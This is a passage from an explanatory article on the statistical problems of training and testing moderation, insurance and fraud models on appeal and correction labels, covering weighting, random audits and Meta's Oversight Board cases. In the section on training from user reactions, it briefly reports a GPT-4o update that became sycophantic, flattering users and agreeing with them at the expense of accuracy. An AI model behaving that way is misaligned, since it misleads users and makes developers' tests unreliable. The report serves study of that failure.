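The best remedy for hospitals is to leave out patients who triggered an alarm, which works because a hospital knows who they are and has plenty of others. The same remedy doesn't work for an operator, because leaving out its uncontested decisions means training only on contested cases again, with the distortions that brings. We also can't use the 17-point loss of specificity in intensive care to estimate how much a moderation model would lose by training on appeals.

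Some decisions involve both mechanisms. If a doctor rejects a recommended drug, the rejection may become a correction label, and the patient's later health reflects the treatment the doctor chose instead. A patient who is wrongly refused rehabilitation may get weaker, so the next request looks more urgent than the first.

### Training on users' reactions

Developers of language models also train them on users' reactions to outputs, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so models trained on these ratings can become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy.

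In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model had become too eager to please. The company said the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from the usual automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI's tests for approving releases did not include one specifically for sycophancy.

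Users who are happy with a wrong answer seldom click thumbs-down, just as people in the running example who are wrongly approved don't appeal. In both cases, the new version looks better on the measure its training improved.

But a rating goes straight into training, whereas an appeal first goes to a reviewer who is supposed to apply a rule, so wanting to win isn't enough. The comparison is closest when that check is missing, such as when the operator loses by default, grants refunds to keep customers happy, or tries to reduce the number of complaints directly, as UnitedHealthcare staff discussed doing. The episode also involved a single update that combined several changes, so it is better evidence that user reactions can make a developer's tests misleading than that repeated retraining makes a model steadily worse.

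## Statistical corrections and random audits

In the running example, group A's appeals alone are consistent with any true error rate from about 11 to 99 percent. Statistical corrections narrow this range by making assumptions about who contests decisions, and audits do so by adding new labels.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

The standard correction for an unrepresentative sample gives more weight to cases that were less likely to enter it. Statisticians call a case's chance of entering the sample its propensity, and the method inverse-propensity weighting. For appeals it has three steps:

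1. Estimate the contest rate π(x) for each kind of case x.
2. Give each contested case a weight of 1/π(x).
3. Use these weights when calculating averages or training the model.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 denials, of which 20 percent are wrongful in A and 40 percent in B, or 30 percent overall. People appeal at a rate of 12 percent in A and 1.5 percent in B, whether or not their denial was wrong. Accurate reviewers would then find 24 wrongful denials among A's 120 appeals and 6 among B's 15. The unweighted error rate is 30 out of 135, or 22 percent, which is too low because most appeals come from A, where fewer denials are wrongful. Weighting each appeal by the inverse of its group's appeal rate (1/0.12 ≈ 8.3 for A and 1/0.015 ≈ 66.7 for B) turns the 24 cases into 200 and the 6 cases into 400. The total is 600 wrongful denials out of 2,000, which is the correct 30 percent.

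The running example has the same appeal rates, 12 percent for A and 1.5 percent for B, and therefore the same weights, but its reviewers overturn 114 of A's 120 appeals and about 14.25 of B's 15. Weighting these counts gives an estimate of 950 wrongful denials out of 1,000 in each group, an error rate of 95 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. The method gives the two groups equal influence, but it can't add the rightful denials that nobody appealed.

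The algebra shows what went wrong. Write Y = 1 for a wrongful denial and C = 1 for a contested one. The weighted average estimates

E[C × Y / π(X)] = E[P(C = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X) / π(X)] = P(Y = 1).

This needs two conditions:

- **No hidden link.** Among cases that look the same in the data, people contest wrong decisions no more often than right ones. Otherwise the first equality fails.
- **Some contests in every kind of case.** π(x) is never zero. Otherwise the formula divides by zero.

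In the running example, whether people appeal depends on whether the denial was wrongful. People in group A appeal 40 percent of wrongful denials and no rightful ones. An operator that knew each group's appeal rate for wrongful denials could divide group A's 114 successful appeals by 0.40 and the other group's 14.25 by 0.05, which gives 285 wrongful denials in each group. Correcting for the 5 percent that reviewers miss would bring both figures to 300. But the appeal log contains only the overall appeal rates of 12 and 1.5 percent.

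Retraining can break the other condition. Once the second version of the model approves everyone in group A, no one in that group has a denial to appeal. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the decision-maker sees outcomes only for people the model accepts. After deployment, one kind of person disappears from the data, and everyone who remains has the same outcome.

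Very low contest rates also make error estimates imprecise. Each appeal from group B stands for about 67 denials. Even without a hidden link, an error rate estimated from group B's 15 appeals would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points for group A's 120 appeals.

### When the hidden link is real

In card fraud detection, investigators check the payments that a model scores as riskiest, and their findings become training labels. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues tried weighting these labels to make them more representative of all payments (*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, 2017), but the alerts became less accurate. The payments most likely to reach an investigator were also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the method gave the least weight to the most useful examples. In a separate check, the researchers picked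 training payments at random from those above €500. Weighting worked there because selection depended only on the amount, which was one of the model's inputs.

A hidden link can even reverse a model's ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) to find patients with blocked heart arteries. Only an invasive test can confirm the diagnosis, and doctors tend to order it for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease.

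The team trained three models on tested patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. On other tested patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Untested patients had no such label, so the team used serious heart events in the next 30 days instead. The AUCs for these patients were 0.381 to 0.478, which means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer of these events. The change of outcome may explain part of the drop, but the ranking also reversed in a simulation that used one outcome throughout. Weights based only on the model's inputs didn't prevent the reversal in that simulation, while weights based on the true chance of being tested did, but they required information the model never received.

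Choosing a different label helped more. Models trained on types of heart attack that show up more clearly on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. The earlier advice to leave out appeals won on new documents follows the same idea, that labels should reflect information the model has.

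### Decision-makers assigned at random

When cases are assigned at random, differences between decision-makers can partly make up for missing labels. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if a loan officer approves them. But if the bank assigns applicants to officers at random, each officer's applicants have the same risk on average, so repayment data from one officer's approvals can help estimate whether applicants another officer refused would have repaid. The study of bail judges described earlier relied on this.

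Suppose one officer approves 70 out of 100 applicants and 15 of them default. Depending on how many of the 30 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all 100 is between 15 and 45 percent. A second officer approves 80 out of 100 and 12 default, which gives a range of 12 to 32 percent. Both ranges describe the same population, so the true rate must lie between 15 and 32 percent.

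Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that ranges built this way are as narrow as the data allow, and train a model to perform as well as possible in the worst case within them. They also give a formula for the exact default rate, which for two officers divides the difference in observed defaults by the difference in approvals. The formula assumes that any private information the officers use doesn't connect the differences in their approval rates to the applicants' risk. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The two officers above violate it, since the formula gives (12 − 15)/(80 − 70), an impossible default rate of minus 30 percent.

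They tested the methods on 10,459 loan applications with known outcomes, hiding the outcomes of those that ten simulated officers refused. Inverse-propensity weighting did about as well as no correction. The new methods' advantage grew as private information played a larger part in the officers' decisions. The range method beat the exact one even where the exact formula's assumption held, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate. However, a formula generated the officers' decisions, and the methods may work less well with real officers.

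An operator whose model makes every decision has no such differences to use, and people decide for themselves whether to appeal. But the operator could create differences by sending a simpler appeal form to a random share of the people it denies. Suppose that with the simpler form, people in group B appeal 60 percent of wrongful denials and 20 percent of rightful ones. Out of 1,000 denials, accurate reviewers would overturn 180 and uphold 140, so the operator would know that between 18 and 86 percent of the denials were wrongful. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than the 1 to 99.9 percent that the original form allows. The simpler form also gets more wrongful denials reversed.

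### Cases on which experts agree

Some cases never get a label because every expert makes the same decision about them. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants charged with murder may be ineligible for bail, so no data exist on what they would do if released. Weighting can't help with a kind of case that has no labels. For these cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' decision as the label. They train a model to predict whether staff at the child-abuse hotline will investigate a call, and they label the call as low risk if the predicted chance is below 5 percent. They use weighting on the remaining calls, which still requires that no hidden factor link the staff's decisions to the outcomes of those calls.

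The method assumes that experts who agree are right. The researchers had made this true in the altered data described earlier, and there the added labels corrected the inflated risk scores. In the unaltered data, the labels made almost no difference to accuracy, probably because staff dismissed few calls with such consistency.

Agreement is harder to establish when only one expert sees each case. A prediction of 95 percent might reflect a real consensus, or one person who handles all the cases of that kind. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* estimates how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and adopts the experts' decision only if no single person or small group drives the prediction.

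The researchers tested this on emergency-room records with 20 simulated experts. The available label was whether the hospital admitted the patient, but the experts also knew that older patients and those in severe pain needed priority. Adding their consistent decisions raised the AUC from 0.796 to about 0.86. The AUC was still 0.816 when half of the experts turned away every woman, but it fell to 0.602 when all of them did, because the method treated their shared prejudice as expertise.

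In that last case, the gap between the rates at which the model selected women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased scenarios. Such a shift doesn't prove bias, since a good correction could also change the gap, but it gives the operator a reason to look closer.

On 46,544 real hotline calls, the combined labels made the model better at identifying families who went on to receive services and families whose reports a social worker confirmed. The model predicted which children would go into foster care about as well as before. The researchers could check these results only on calls that staff had investigated.

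Like the test for unseen evidence described earlier, the method needs expert decisions on cases that nobody appealed.

### What a random audit adds

A random audit needs no assumption about who appeals. For the audit of 100 denials per group suggested earlier, the standard error of the 30 percent estimate is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.046,

or about 4.6 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 21 and 39 percent. That is not very precise, but it easily rules out the 1.4 percent that the appeal log suggests for group B, since at that rate an audit of 100 would find one or two wrongful denials.

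Halving the standard error takes four times as many audits. Comparisons between groups are even less precise, with a standard error of 6.5 points, so a true gap of less than about 13 points could easily go unnoticed. Audits this small can also miss rare errors. If 1 percent of denials were wrongful, an audit of 100 denials would have a 37 percent chance of finding no wrongful ones.

Audits also find individual mistakes more slowly than appeals do. In the running example, reviewers find a wrongful denial in 95 percent of appeals, compared with 30 percent of randomly chosen denials. The operator should use appeals to correct as many wrongful denials as possible and audits to estimate how many remain.

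Auditing uncontested denials also provides the contest rates needed for weighting. If about 20 of 100 audited denials in group A are wrongful, the group's 880 uncontested denials include about 180 wrongful ones. Adding the 120 that were appealed gives about 300 wrongful denials, so people appealed about 40 percent of them. The same calculation for group B gives 5 percent.

A simulated fraud investigation in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse company data, shows what an audit can catch. A delivery company's risk system had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, 199 of whom were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it never deactivated were thieves too. As its instructions recommended, GPT-6 Astra used these past decisions, along with confirmed thefts, as labels, and it built a model with an AUC of 0.932 against them. That high score didn't reveal the missed thieves, whereas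 a random audit of 100 of the 456 couriers would have found about 56.

### Combining a small audit with many correction labels

An operator with 200 audited cases and thousands of cheap labels doesn't have to choose between them. It can calculate the error rate from the cheap labels and use the audit to estimate how far off that rate is. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general version of this in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. With N cases in total, n of them audited, the estimate is

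(1/N) × Σ fᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ),

where f is the cheap label, Y is the auditor's answer, the first sum covers all cases and the second only the audited ones. If the log's labels serve as f in group B, the first part is 1.4 percent. In the audit, 30 percent of denials are wrongful and the log marks about 1.4 percent as wrong, so the second part is 28.6 points and the total is 30 percent.

The log's labels can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the audit measures their bias, but their quality affects precision. With 100 audits, they cut the standard error from 4.6 to 3.9 points in group A, but only to 4.5 in group B, where the log contains little information. A better source of labels helps more. If a separate model agreed with the auditors on 90 percent of denials and erred equally often in both directions, the standard error would fall to 3.2 points, which would take 210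 audits without the model. The model must not have been trained on the audited cases, or its errors will look smaller than they are.

Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than one based on the audit alone. A later version of the method therefore multiplies the predictions by a factor λ, which is chosen from the data and shrinks towards zero if the predictions don't help.

Training can use the same correction. For a model with internal numbers θ and penalty ℓ, the operator minimises

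average of ℓ(f; θ) over all cases + average of [ℓ(Y; θ) − ℓ(f; θ)] over audited cases.

On average, the second part cancels the false labels' effect on the first. A model that learned a single error rate for each group would learn 30 percent for both. But a useful model has to learn much more than that. If each group contains 20 kinds of denial, 100 audits per group provide five of each, and the estimated error rate for each kind has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A small audit can therefore correct the model's overall error rate and a few broad patterns, but it can't do much to correct finer ones.

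### Letting some blocked payments through

Auditors can reopen a denied insurance claim, but they often can't tell from the record of a blocked payment whether the customer was honest. To find out, the operator has to let through some payments it would otherwise block and see which ones lead to chargebacks.

Suppose a company blocks 10,000 payments and releases a random 2 percent of them. Over the following weeks, 120 of the 200 released payments lead to chargebacks and 80 don't. The company can then estimate that about 40 percent of its blocked customers were honest, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. It could not have learned this from the appeals and chargebacks in its ordinary log. If the average fraudulent payment is $50, the audit costs $6,000, minus whatever the company earns from the 80 honest customers.

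These labels are well suited to inverse-propensity weighting. Each released payment gets a weight of 50, and because a random number generator chose it, no hidden factor links its release to whether it was fraudulent. The company can also vary the odds of release to save money. It might release 5 percent of the payments it only just blocked and 0.5 percent of those it considers almost certainly fraudulent, with weights of 20 and 200. Some labels will still be wrong, because some customers never notice a fraudulent charge and others dispute purchases they made.

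Ant International's comparison of fraud models, described earlier, was an extreme version of this. Releasing a small random share costs much less.

### When a random action could do harm

Releasing a payment mostly costs money, which the company that wants the data can cover. It should say explicitly that it will, since under the normal rules the merchant may have to bear a chargeback. Even if the company pays, a cardholder whose card was stolen still has the trouble of reporting it.

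Other random actions could harm people who never agreed to take the risk. A platform that restored a random share of removed threats would learn something about its model but put the people threatened at risk. Moderators can instead judge removed posts without restoring them, and reviewers can judge most insurance denials without reversing them. When an expert can determine the right answer from the file, an audit gives the operator a label without subjecting anyone to a random decision.

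Cases are hard when the answer depends on what happens next, such as whether a patient would recover without treatment. Medical researchers can assign treatments at random when doctors don't know which option is better and patients consent. Wanting better training data doesn't meet that standard by itself. An operator can restrict random actions to cases where the options are about equally good and any harm would be small and reversible. For all other cases, it has no labels from random actions and must rely on expert judgement.

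An audit of 100 denials from each group would identify about 60 people the operator had wrongly denied. It would be hard to justify recording those errors as data without reversing the decisions. Checks can also burden people who did nothing wrong. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) notes that investigating an insurance claim takes staff time and can annoy the customer.

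### Experiments in fraud detection

Fraud teams have worked on these problems for longer than most because they get two different sets of labels. Investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments and report back within a day or so. For all other payments, the company waits a set time for customers to dispute the charge and treats undisputed payments as genuine.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argued that mixing investigators' findings with delayed labels wastes the investigators' work, because a few hundred recent findings have little influence on a model also trained on a huge number of older labels. They trained one model only on the findings and another only on the delayed labels, then averaged the two predicted probabilities of fraud. They tested this on more than 75 million European card payments, about 0.2 percent of them fraudulent, assuming that investigators could check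 100 cards a day.

The averaged model found more fraud among those 100 cards than a single model trained on the pooled labels did. When the researchers joined payments from different months to create a sudden change, the averaged model lost 7.7 percent of its accuracy, while a model trained only on delayed labels lost 12.5 percent. Equal weights worked about as well as weights chosen afterwards for each day.

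The model trained only on investigators' findings also beat the pooled model at picking cards to check, but it was by far the worst at ranking payments overall. Labels from contested or suspicious cases can therefore be very good for deciding which suspicious case to examine next but poor for judging ordinary ones. The test counts unnoticed fraud as genuine payments, a weakness described in earlier sections.

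Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also considered having investigators check some payments purely because their labels would be informative. They rejected the idea as unrealistic, since each such check would replace a check on a riskier payment and investigators would ignore the requests. A follow-up, *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), kept the weighted average of two models and examined several ways of choosing payments to check. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) reports that adding human labels raised AUC by an average of 7.24 percent on one dataset and 5.32 percent on another. Human labels clearly help, but these results don't measure how much better a representative set would do.

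Revelas and colleagues show why checking only the most suspicious cases can stop a model from learning. In their simulation, two features of a claim, each between 0 and 1, affect the chance of fraud, and both have a true weight of 1. The insurer starts by guessing weights of 2 and 1 and always investigates the claim with the highest predicted risk. That claim always has both features at 1, so investigating it reveals only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 2 and 0 would fit just as well as 1 and 1, and after 1,000 investigations the insurer still has the wrong values.

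Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted risk. If three claims have predicted risks of 50, 30 and 20 percent and the insurer can investigate one, those are also their chances of selection. In the simulation, this recovered the true weights. It didn't need inverse-propensity weighting, because selection depended only on data that the model had, and the model had the right form. Appeals lack that advantage, since appellants often know things that aren't in the model's data. They haven't proved that the strategy always works, and testing it on real claims would require a set investigated at random.

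Another approach treats unconfirmed cases as unlabelled rather than honest. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) does this by estimating the share of frauds that go unrecorded, assuming that every fraud is equally likely to be missed. The equivalent assumption is false in the running example, where the log records about 21 percent of wrongful denials across both groups. Dividing each group's recorded rate by 0.21 gives an error rate of 53 percent for group A and 7 percent for group B. This corrects the overall average to 30 percent but leaves the false eightfold gap between the groups.

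Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, examines how many random audits a fraud team should do. In this scheme, staff review every payment until the audits provide enough evidence to approve low-risk ones automatically. Audits therefore use up staff time now but can save more of it later. On about 334,000 online card payments, with labels arriving after three days and a fraud limit of 2 percent among approved payments, the total workload was:

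| Payments audited | Payments that staff had to review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The company could approve fewer payments automatically if it audited too few, because it had less evidence, but if it audited too many, the audits became most of the review work. On one day at the 10 percent audit rate, it had 6,643 completed audits, 85 of which had found fraud. That was enough to be confident that the fraud rate was below 2 percent, so it approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically. Staff reviewed 798 payments, including 308 approved ones that were audited. The fraud rate among the automatic approvals turned out to be 1.48 percent.

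Confirming a lower fraud rate requires auditing far more cases. Even if an audit finds no fraud, it must cover 149 cases to give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 percent, and 2,995 to give the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent.

Audit results also go out of date. Deng proves that past labels can't guarantee today's fraud rate without some limit on how fast that rate can change. When the scheme allowed for a possible rise in the fraud rate of 0.05 percentage points a day, the share of payments it could approve automatically fell from 84 to 5 percent. All the audits were simulated on datasets with known labels, so the study leaves out auditors' mistakes and any reluctance to check payments that look innocent.

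## Re-review, independent tests and rules for updates

Correction labels have many flaws, but an operator can do a lot of damage by ignoring appeals. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the independent Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's moderation decisions, explains what went wrong.

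A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a "Media Matching Service bank", a store of images that Meta's staff have already judged. The system turns each banked image into a string of data called a hash, looks for the same image elsewhere and treats every match the same way. This bank covered criminal organisations and the system removed any matches, so one mistake took down the cartoon in many places. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters such a bank, but this evidently didn't prevent the error.

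Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 times, or 98 percent. Successful appeals restored individual posts, but the image stayed in the bank until the Board took the case, so the system kept removing other posts that contained it. Meta had an alert for banked images with many successful appeals. It went off around the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had reviewed the image again.

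In the case that reached the Board, Meta's reviewer had rejected the user's appeal and upheld the removal under a different rule, the one on violence and incitement. Meta later conceded that both the original removal and the appeal decision were wrong. It also reversed all the other removals, so the reviewers who rejected the remaining appeals were presumably wrong too. A log of correction labels would have contained 210 copies of the cartoon marked "allowed" and 5 marked "forbidden".

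### Pausing to look again

An operator can respond to a successful appeal by checking the rule or image that caused the removal, without using the outcome as a training label. Several remedies in Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022) work this way. Alerts flag spikes in appeals, and staff review the images responsible. They move wrongly banked images to "ignore" banks, which protect them from future removal. For some banks, staff identify content with a high appeal rate within 48 hours.

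Meta also expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a cluster of content and sends it for re-review after a small number of successful appeals, provided that successes are reasonably common compared with failures. Meta gives no thresholds, but a handful of appeals could be enough. Suppose matching pauses for an image if at least three of its first five appeals succeed. If reviewers overturn 95 percent of wrongful removals and 5 percent of rightful ones, the rule would pause matching for 99.9 percent of wrongly banked images and 0.1 percent of rightly banked ones. It would almost certainly have paused matching for the cartoon within five appeals.

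A false pause usually costs one extra review, although for images of child abuse even a short pause could do serious harm.

Unequal contest rates do less damage here than in training. If people appeal 40 percent of wrongful removals, as in group A of the running example, an image gets its fifth appeal after about 13 removals. At group B's rate of 5 percent, that takes about 100. Group B waits longer, but the rule never counts the group's removals as correct. An image that only 20 people in group B post would get about one appeal, so the rule would probably miss it.

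### What Meta has reported since

Meta's report to the Board on the second half of 2025 describes a somewhat different trigger. When a banked item produces many matches, enforcement pauses for a review, and if reviewers miss their target time, enforcement against that item stops permanently. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) adds that the system looks for increases in matches with content that breaks no rules.

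Counting matches helps people who never appeal. The permanent stop also makes Meta, rather than users, bear the consequences of a slow review, which is right in a case like the cartoon's. But Meta shared the target time only with the Board, so outsiders can't tell how long a wrongly banned image might keep causing removals. An image released because a review was late is also released by default, so an operator that copies this rule shouldn't label it "allowed".

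Meta refused the Board's request to publish error rates for its banks, saying the rates would give an incomplete picture because later steps in the system can fix earlier mistakes. It now tracks how often reviewers overturn decisions, along with other measures, on an internal dashboard, but holds that it shouldn't base enforcement on overturn rates alone.

A bigger change came in 2025, when Meta began to rely less on automated detection and more on user reports. This should reduce wrongful automatic removals, but the selection problem remains because people also choose whether to report. A hateful post may never be reported if everyone in the group where it appears agrees with it.

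Reports can also fail at the review stage. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* concerns a post accusing Jewish people of blackmailing politicians, which Meta left up after a user reported it. Meta removed it after the Board asked. The Board had also recommended that Meta publish accuracy figures that can be compared across languages and regions. Meta has launched a first version of a new accuracy measure but, according to the Board, has not yet shared the data.

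More of the review is now automated too. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026. Meta told the newspaper that the models make 13 percent fewer errors than people. If so, many re-reviews will improve, but a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. In a case about footage of a strike at Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, described in the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), a classifier's score determined both the removal of the post and the rejection of the appeal, so the appeal added no information. The EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means but leaves them plenty of room to decide how much a human supervisor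 does.

Meta can arrange quick human review under legal pressure, but most users don't have a court backing them. During Brazil's 2026 election, when an electoral court was threatening daily fines, Meta's listed measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

### Correcting an image and retraining a classifier

Removing the cartoon from the bank affects only that image. A reviewer can look at it once and know what the correction will do.

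A classifier, a model that sorts new posts into categories, generalises from its labels. If Meta trained one on 210 copies of the cartoon marked "allowed", it might learn to allow this drawing, police crests, political cartoons, or pictures of people being beaten. All four would fit the labels equally well. Allowing pictures of people being beaten would let through posts that break the rules, and their authors wouldn't appeal.

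Because the bank is narrow, it can't help with a redrawn version of the cartoon or with an error that affects thousands of different pictures. In one of the Board's first cases, the error came from a nudity classifier, not from any single banked image. The classifier removed an Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allow nipples in images that raise awareness of the disease. It missed the context even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese.

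Meta improved Instagram's ability to recognise text and other signs that a post is about breast cancer. Over 30 days in 2023, this contributed to sending human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. That is about 83 a day, a light load for a company of Meta's size. Reviewers could still remove a post if the new signals were misleading.

### From a correction to a label

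An operator may still want to train on its corrections, but it should first give the person who won the appeal what they are owed, because that doesn't need to wait for a decision about labels. Before adding the case to a training set, the operator needs to know why the decision changed, whether someone else would independently reach the same answer, and what each reviewer could see.

The reason for a reversal matters because some reversals have nothing to do with model error. Meta lets people who appeal a hate speech removal explain what they meant. In February 2024 it received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten of those appealing used this option. Of these, one in five said the post was meant to raise awareness, and one in three, or roughly 1.9 million, said it was a joke. Some people will say they were joking about posts they meant seriously, so the reviewer should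 record whether the explanation was true and whether it changed the ruling.

The second reviewer should rule without seeing the first decision. In the earlier example, a model with 95 percent accuracy and a reviewer with 90 percent accuracy disagree in 140 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer is right in only 45 of them. The operator now sends all 140 to a second reviewer, who is also 90 percent accurate, and keeps an override as a label only if the second reviewer agrees with it.

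| How the second reviewer works | Overrides confirmed | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every case independently | 50 | 81% |
| Copies the first ruling half the time | 95 | 45% |

A second reviewer who sees the first ruling and often follows it confirms nearly twice as many overrides as one who works independently, and most of them are wrong. High agreement between reviewers is therefore a poor sign of quality unless they worked independently.

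A second reviewer whose queue contains only appeals knows that someone objected to every decision in it, even if the first ruling is hidden. The operator can mix in uncontested cases and also hide the model's output. Even then, two people who share a blind spot will make the same mistake separately. The physicians who reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it are an example.

Keeping the evidence is also important. Suppose a patient appeals the knee scan denial from the earlier example and attaches physiotherapy notes. The second reviewer can rule twice, first on the original claim and then with the notes. If the ruling changes from "deny" to "pay", the notes made the difference. If the reviewer would have paid on the original claim, the model made a mistake that retraining could help correct.

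The reviewer may also have seen less than the model. After a case about a poem on political protests in Argentina, the Board asked Meta to let moderators see every image in a post, even when the system sends only one of them for review. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether it could do this. If a model scores a whole post and a moderator judges one picture from it, their disagreement may be weak evidence about either's accuracy.

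Re-review makes labels expensive, which takes away much of their appeal. The operator can save money by re-reviewing only the cases it intends to train on. But it shouldn't simply discard cases on which the two reviewers disagree, because these are often the hardest, and a model trained without them would learn mostly from easy cases. A policy expert can settle some of them, and the operator can mark the rest as uncertain.

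### Why checking only the disagreements is misleading

Even when the labels are collected carefully, the new version needs a separate test. In earlier examples, models that approved or denied everyone scored 95 and 93.6 percent on data from the same log they were trained on. Medical researchers went wrong decades ago with one obvious fix, which is to have an expert recheck the test cases on which the model and the log disagree.

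In the 1990s, new DNA tests for chlamydia could detect infections that the standard method, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, often missed. Researchers comparing the two therefore used a further test on patients with conflicting results, and corrected the record if it supported the DNA test. The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised this method, called discrepant analysis, in *The discrepancies in discrepant analysis* (1996) because patients on whom both tests agreed got no further test. A mistake made by both tests therefore stayed in the record as a correct result for the DNA test.

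The same thing happens with a model. Suppose its test set contains 1,000 cases with labels from the appeal log, and an expert who is never wrong rechecks the 80 on which the model and the label disagree:

| | Cases | Against the original labels | After rechecking disagreements | After rechecking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Only the model right | 40 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
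| Only the label right | 40 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both wrong | 60 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| **Measured accuracy** | | **92%** | **96%** | **90%** |

The recheck raises the model's measured accuracy from 92 to 96 percent, further from the true figure of 90. The expert rechecks only disagreements, so the recheck can raise measured accuracy but never lower it. Deciding each of the 80 cases by coin toss would also have given an expected measured accuracy of 96 percent.

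If the expert makes no mistakes, the remaining error equals the share of cases in which the model and the label are both wrong, which is 6 percent here. In the earlier example of independent mistakes, that share was 5 cases out of 1,000, so discrepant analysis would overstate the model's accuracy by only half a percentage point. Training on the reviewer's labels makes the problem serious because the model learns the reviewer's mistakes.

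The method can then favour the worse version. Suppose the old version was 92 percent accurate and made the same mistake as the label in only 2 percent of cases. Rechecking disagreements would give it a score of 94 percent and the new version 96 percent, even though the old version is better.

Rechecking a random sample of the agreements fixes this with little extra work. If the expert also examines 100 of the 920 cases on which the model and label agree, they should find six or seven shared mistakes, or about 60 across all 920. The model's estimated accuracy is then 90 percent, with a standard error of about 2 points, and the expert has reviewed 180 cases instead of 1,000.

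### A test for release

The safest test set is a random audit sample that the operator keeps out of training. It includes uncontested cases and both kinds of decision, and blind reviewers label it. Contested cases can be added as a separate test of whether the new version has fixed known errors, such as the cartoon error.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes measuring the accuracy of removals by labeling samples of the content Meta has acted on, whether or not anyone appealed. Two people may label an item, with a third added if they disagree. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. These figures are much more informative about removals in general than the share of appeals that succeed.

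They still leave out harmful posts that Meta failed to remove. Using a third labeller only when the first two disagree also has the weakness of discrepant analysis, since nobody checks the cases where they agree. If the sample contains only removed posts, the labellers can work out what Meta decided in every case. Mixing in posts that stayed up would prevent that.

Averages can hide problems too. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures accuracy separately for each kind of violation, because it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 200 million pieces of spam with 99 percent accuracy and 8 million violent posts with 70 percent accuracy. Overall accuracy is 97.9 percent. Applying that rate to the violent posts would give an estimate of about 170,000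 wrongful removals, when the actual number is 2.4 million. For the same reason, an operator testing a new version should check results separately for different groups of people.

The labels in a test set can also drift as reviewing practices change. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured share of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. Such changes could also shift a model's accuracy figures, so an operator should test the old and new versions on the same cases, labelled under the same rules. Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure how common violating content is. If a similar model enforces the rules, both models may miss the same posts.

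When the operator only needs to know whether the new version beats the old one, it can save a lot of work by reviewing only the cases on which the two versions differ. This resembles discrepant analysis but doesn't have its bias. If both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case can't affect the difference in their error counts.

In the retraining example, the model appeared more accurate when measured against the log if it approved everyone in group A. A blind review of 100 of those requests, picked at random, would have shown the operator before release that accuracy had actually dropped. The old version would have been right in about 70 and the new one in about 30. This shortcut can't reveal the 300 wrongful denials in group B, because both versions get them wrong. To find those, the operator needs the full random sample.

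### The EU's rule on feedback loops

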